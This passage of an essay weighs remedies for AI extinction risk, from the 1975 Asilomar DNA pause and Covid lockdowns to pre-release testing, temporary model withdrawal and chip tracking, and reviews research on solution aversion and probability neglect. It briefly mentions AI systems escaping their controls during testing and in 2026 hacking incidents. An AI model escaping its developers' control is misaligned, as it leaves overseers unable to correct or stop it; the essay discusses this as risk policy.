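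In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Laboratories complied until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The American government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents didn't happen. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, so the pause can't have held the field back for long.

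James Watson, who signed the letter, later regretted it and thought the danger had been imaginary. Others complain that scientists made the decision without the public and left biological weapons off the agenda. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to develop such weapons through genetic engineering. The pause worked because it was short, covered a few kinds of experiment and involved people who wanted to comply. An AI halt would have to bind companies with billions of dollars at stake and governments that distrust each other.

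### The comparison with Covid

Lind's headline calls fear of extinction by AI "the new Covid panic", and the subheading reads "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". Vice President Vance has made the same comparison.

Covid policy certainly did harm. Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that schoolchildren lost about a third of a year's learning during the pandemic. The benefits are much more disputed. Flaxman and colleagues (2020) estimated that lockdowns and other measures had saved 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries by early May 2020, but Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2023) estimated in a review that lockdowns that spring prevented only about 3% of Covid deaths. Much of the gap arises because the researchers made different assumptions about what people would have done without orders, since many were already staying at home. Lind's comparison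 is strongest here, because governments can impose a heavy burden and still not know years later how much good it did.

The comparison is still no reason to doubt the danger from AI, because the pandemic was real, with almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the World Health Organization's estimate. Some of the governments that overreacted had first reacted too slowly. Infections doubled every few days in early 2020, so a country that waited for certainty often had both more deaths and a longer lockdown. If AI develops quickly, that is a reason to prepare early.

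Governments could also change their Covid policies, lifting a lockdown that wasn't working or imposing one after a bad month, and most people survived either mistake. Governments can likewise end a halt to AI, though the economic losses remain. But extinction can't be undone. Lind is wary of leaving AI to self-regulation, partly because self-regulation has worked mostly in industries such as video games, where little can go wrong for the public. So he too thinks firmer rules make sense where more harm is possible.

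### Leashes, muzzles and trial periods

In the pet argument, the owner either keeps the pet or gets rid of it. Dog owners have many other options, such as a leash, a muzzle, a trainer or a fence. Similar measures for AI provide some of the safety of a drastic response with much less sacrifice, and governments can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

Testing models before release is the cheapest remedy. Alexander, quoted by Strange Loop Canon, estimates that safety tests add a thousandth to the cost of training a model, or about 1% once staff, complexity and delay are included. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* disputes this figure on the grounds that outside evaluators slow down everyone around them, a delay that doesn't appear in any budget. Suppose 1% is right and a model costs $10 billion to train. The tests then cost $100 million, which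 equals the value of ten lives at $10 million each. Counting only the 330 million people in the United States, the tests break even if they reduce the probability of extinction by one in 33 million. Even if the true cost is ten times higher, the pet argument is no reason to reject testing unless the tests have almost no effect on the risk.

A government can also withdraw a model temporarily. In June 2026 the American government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Astral Codex Ten recounts that officials feared people would use Claude Fable for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic added safeguards. For customers, losing a product for 20 days was a much smaller loss than giving up AI. But the government was trying to prevent misuse by people, and taking a model off the market would do little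 against one that escaped control while its developers were still testing it.

Other measures mainly keep a later halt possible. *The Closing Window* (2026) asks what governments would need in order to restrain AI if they came to believe it was too dangerous. Its plan depends on tracking chip production closely enough that new chips go only to monitored data centres. Tracking takes little away from anyone now, and without it a government that wanted a halt in 2030 might not know where the chips were. Similarly, registering a dog tells the authorities where it lives without restraining it.

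Scher and colleagues don't think half-measures are enough in the end, because nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. But their plan has a staged version that begins with small steps, so a government could start before deciding whether to finish. The risk is that the government never goes further, or that it keeps temporary controls long after they stop being useful.

Officials can guard against both by agreeing in advance on what would make them tighten or loosen the controls, which Ford's advisers failed to do. AI companies haven't settled this either. In an essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He therefore accepts a drastic remedy under some conditions, and outsiders could hold him to that more easily if he named the test results that would change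 his mind.

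## How dislike of a remedy turns into disbelief in the threat

Amodei rejects a pause in AI development, yet he still thinks AI could be very dangerous. That position is consistent, but many people find it uncomfortable to hold. It is easier to start by objecting that a halt would do too much harm and end up believing that there was never much to worry about. Even a strong objection to a halt doesn't show that a disaster is unlikely, because it is only about what people should do.

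### A good reason for a choice, a bad reason for a belief

Logicians call this mistake the appeal to consequences. It means concluding that a claim is false because it would be unwelcome if true. A patient who may need an amputation can reasonably ask whether the operation is worth it, but dreading the loss of a leg is not evidence that the leg is healthy.

Under the break-even rule, the loss a remedy is sure to cause affects only how much risk the remedy has to remove. If that loss doubles and the remedy creates no new dangers, it has to remove twice as much risk, but the probability of disaster without it does not change.

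Ronacher objects to where power would end up under pacing, but he doesn't conclude from this that the danger is unreal, so his reasoning is correct. An executive would be making the mistake if he argued that, because a halt would give China the lead, the danger must be exaggerated. Huang came close when he dismissed the danger and warned against overreaction in the same interview, but he didn't say that his worry about overreaction was why he dismissed the danger, and he may have had separate reasons for each view.

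A proposed remedy can sometimes be indirect evidence about the danger. If the person who warns you about your dog also owns the local kennels, the warning is weaker evidence that the dog is dangerous. Vance's suspicion that AI companies want regulation for their own benefit is a reasonable argument of this kind. But such an argument can at most justify ignoring the warning, and even without the warning you might not have thought the dog was safe.

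People can also reasonably ask for stronger evidence before a long halt than before an audit. Jurors do something similar when they acquit a defendant they think is probably guilty. They require strong evidence to convict because a wrongful conviction would be so bad, but they still think the defendant probably did it.

### The experiments on solution aversion

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four psychological studies of the tendency to doubt that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay wanted to explain why American Republicans are more sceptical of climate science than Democrats, and suspected that many Republicans objected less to the science than to the regulation usually proposed in response.

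In the main climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read about a policy of government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others read about a free-market policy, such as one relying on innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 55% of those who read about the free-market policy believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

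Democrats seem to do this too. In an experiment on violent break-ins, Campbell and Kay proposed either looser or tighter gun laws as the solution. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the solution was looser laws. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reports that liberals expressed much more concern about intruders when they thought gun control would reduce the violence. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014).

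The climate result is striking, but the samples were small, with 120 to 188 people in each experiment. If half of a 120-person sample were Republicans and half of them read about each policy, each percentage would come from about 30 people, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 percentage points.

A more charitable explanation is that a Republican who sees a forecast next to a carbon tax may guess that a political opponent wrote the forecast, and so trust it less. This would be distrust of a source, like distrust of the kennel owner, and it could be mistaken without being wishful thinking.

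### Whether the effect holds up

Later studies give solution aversion some support. *Not My Pandemic* (2021) tested it on 438 Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the virus when the experiment drew attention to government regulation. Liberals became less willing to support emergency authorization of vaccines when the experiment drew attention to market-oriented solutions. Only the conservatives' reaction clearly fits the theory, because the liberals changed their minds about a remedy rather than the threat, which is reasonable when you learn something you dislike about the remedy.

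In a larger experiment, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England, researchers told some participants that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might supplement limits on emissions. Those participants then disagreed less along cultural lines about whether the climate science was valid. One would expect this if some people had been rejecting the science because limits on emissions seemed to be the only remedy.

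Other attempts to persuade conservatives have gone badly. Zhou (2016) gave 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents messages that linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters. The messages didn't persuade them, and tended to backfire among those most interested in politics. Each message ended with a call for public action, so the study didn't isolate the effect of changing the remedy. The related claim that environmental appeals work better on conservatives when they draw on conservative values failed a preregistered replication in 2026, according to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications.

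*A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) poses the most serious challenge. The researchers recruited 4,000 American adults for a set of experiments and committed to a method before collecting data. In one experiment, about 800 people could take $20 from a donation to fight climate change and keep it, which gave them a motive to believe that other people, or no one, had caused climate change. About 800 others could only divide the money between two climate charities. Everyone then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubted that humans were the main cause of global warming, and could earn money for accuracy.

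About 41% of the people who could take the $20 did so. Yet the group that could take the money guessed that 33 scientists were doubtful, while the other group guessed 36. This small difference was the opposite of what Stoetzer and Zimmermann had predicted, and could easily have been due to chance.

Their experiment varied people's self-interest, not the proposed policy, so it doesn't refute Campbell and Kay. Twenty dollars may also be too small a sum for people to need an excuse. But paying people to be accurate may matter more, because someone who tells a survey that the planet isn't warming may be expressing opposition to a carbon tax, and might answer differently with money at stake. If so, dislike of a remedy changes what people say about a danger more than what they believe.

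Ordinary opinion surveys can't settle this, because they show only that the two attitudes are correlated. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy among 433 Republicans, but acknowledged that opposition to the policy might have caused the disbelief. Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, reviewed experiments on changing people's minds about the climate. They report that calling a charge a "carbon offset" instead of a "carbon tax" removed the partisan gap in support for it, but also that few studies of how to present a policy measured behaviour. Dislike of a remedy probably does increase disbelief in the threat, at least in what people say, but the effect may well be smaller than the jump from 22% to 55% suggests.

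### The missing experiment on AI

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment on AI, though it would be easy to run. Researchers could ask three groups to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, one after reading about a programme of safety tests, one after reading about a worldwide halt enforced by airstrikes, and one without reading about any remedy. If the group that read about airstrikes gave the lowest estimate, solution aversion would be a plausible reason.

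The nearest thing so far happened by accident in 2023. Altman and Amodei did not sign the March letter calling for a six-month pause. In May both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It named no particular remedy. This shows that people will acknowledge a danger more publicly when they don't also have to endorse a halt, but not that the letter changed what either man believed.

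Self-interest doesn't reliably produce disbelief, either. Hubinger works for a company that a halt would badly hurt, yet he publicly warns of extinction. Self-interest could also bias people toward belief. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators might welcome a halt for that reason alone, and so be too quick to accept a high estimate of the chance of extinction.

### How a vivid disaster hides the odds

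People who fear AI are more likely to make a different mistake, which is to picture the disaster so clearly that they stop asking how likely it is. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Other people imagined some chance of losing $20. The median answers were:

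| Chance of the bad outcome | Payment to avoid losing $20 | Payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the chance of losing money rose from 1% to 99%, people offered 18 times as much to avoid it. When the chance of the shock rose by the same amount, they offered less than one and a half times as much. If avoiding a 99% chance of the shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about ten cents, but people offered $7.

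Pleasant outcomes had a similar effect. When participants chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, 70% took the money if both were certain, but 65% preferred the kiss if each had only a 1% chance.

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, named the tendency and applied it to law. He argued that people who feel strong emotions focus on the bad outcome and give too little attention to its probability, and that governments then regulate remote dangers because voters demand it. In his own experiment, on cancer from arsenic in drinking water, when he described the cancer in gruesome terms, people would typically pay about as much to remove a one-in-a-million risk as one ten times larger.

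Emotion may not be the whole explanation. The psychologists Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people respond to probability better when the outcome is money because the calculation is easier. It is easy to work out 1% of $20 but hard to say what 1% of an electric shock is worth. Both explanations give reason to worry about how people respond to the probability of extinction from AI, because extinction is frightening and hard to value in money.

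Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability usually have some effect on people, and that they pay more attention to the odds when they can see what they would lose by taking a precaution. He cites a study in which frequent flyers were less willing than others to put up with delays and expense to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. Dog owners are in much the same position, because they see every day what they would lose by giving up the dog. But someone who has never used AI, and has no sick relative waiting for a new drug, can call for a halt without noticing any loss.

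### From a grave danger to any remedy

Overreaction can kill people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,600 extra road deaths within a year. Driving seemed cautious because most people were thinking about hijackings rather than car crashes.

In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue that fear also often leads people to exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures. They call one result "action bias", a readiness to act on a risk even when it is very small, and expect it to be strongest when whoever acts can get credit for it.

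Together, these errors lead people from "everyone could die" to "we must stop AI no matter what". The first statement gives only the size of the loss. Someone who pictures drones hunting down the last survivors may never ask how much a halt would lower the risk or what people would have to give up. If one country halted AI alone, for example, its people might feel they had done their duty while rival countries kept building it and the risk hardly changed.

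This isn't a fair description of everyone who wants a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length that the catastrophe is likely, so they can't be neglecting its probability, even if their estimate is too high. Sunstein also makes an exception when nobody can assign a probability, because he thinks people might then do well to concentrate on the worst case. That exception covers much of the dispute about AI, but not someone who accepts a figure of 0.1% and then behaves as if it were 50%.

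The same psychology can make people too relaxed. They judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall examples of it, and Sunstein notes that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there hasn't been a flood recently. Nobody can recall a human extinction, and until the hacking incidents of 2026, most people couldn't recall an AI system escaping its controls either. The alarm that autumn may have come as much from those memorable examples as from any change in the long-term risk. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests using this tendency by reminding people of cases where things went wrong, which makes them more likely to protect themselves.

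### What a dog or a tiger cub does to a listener

The pet argument encourages both mistakes in favor of doing nothing. The thought of a spaniel eating its owner is too comic to take seriously, while giving the spaniel away is painful and easy to imagine. Hinton's tiger cub analogy does the reverse, because listeners can easily picture the attack and hardly mind losing an animal that no sensible person would keep. Either analogy, sound or not, leaves the listener with a rough probability of disaster that nobody has stated or defended.

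Experiments on metaphor give some idea of how strong such an effect might be. For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a "beast" and others that it was a "virus", but both groups saw the same statistics. In one version of the experiment, 71% of the "beast" group wanted more law enforcement, compared with 54% of the "virus" group, which was more inclined to suggest social reforms. The gap was larger than the one between Republicans and Democrats. When asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the statistics, and only about 3% mentioned the metaphor.

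The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, which suggests that it works by shaping how people interpret the facts that follow. Someone who opens a conversation about AI by comparing it to a dog or a tiger may therefore have more influence than someone who ends with the comparison.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers tried to confirm the finding with four experiments. They added a version of the report without either metaphor and, in two of the experiments, also asked people for their views beforehand. They found no effect of the metaphor. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first experiments, and that the metaphors still made a difference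 once they had updated their materials. The effect is evidently fragile, and 17 percentage points is probably near the top of its range.

Animal comparisons for AI could have a weaker or stronger effect than these metaphors. Most readers didn't notice the word "beast", whereas a listener can hardly miss being told that AI is like a tiger cub, and can object, as Pomeroy did to Bengio. On the other hand, most people already have opinions about crime but know little about advanced AI, so they may rely on a comparison in place of facts. The crime experiments measured which remedy people preferred, not how likely they thought anything was, so they are only indirect evidence that comparing AI to a dog or a tiger would change anyone's estimate of the risk.

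### Two questions for checking a judgement

You can check for both mistakes by changing one part of the problem at a time. The first test is to imagine that AI development could stop for ten years without delaying any medicines, putting anyone out of work or helping a rival country. If your estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 5%, your dislike of the halt was holding it down. If it falls, the halt's appeal was pushing it up.

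The other question is whether you would think the remedy equally wise if the danger were dull. For example, the world's soils might be gradually failing, with the same chance of killing the same number of people by the same date as rogue AI. Banning a very useful fertilizer might reduce that risk as much as halting AI would reduce the AI risk, and do as much harm. Someone who supports the halt but would refuse the ban is probably responding to the drama of the AI story, while someone who rejects the halt but would accept the ban may find killer machines too much like science fiction to take seriously.

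It is hard to answer honestly, because almost none of the people who read about Addison noticed what had influenced them. It helps to write down a probability for the threat before hearing about any remedy. It also helps to decide, before hearing what the danger is, the largest sacrifice you would make to remove a risk of that size, and to write that down too.
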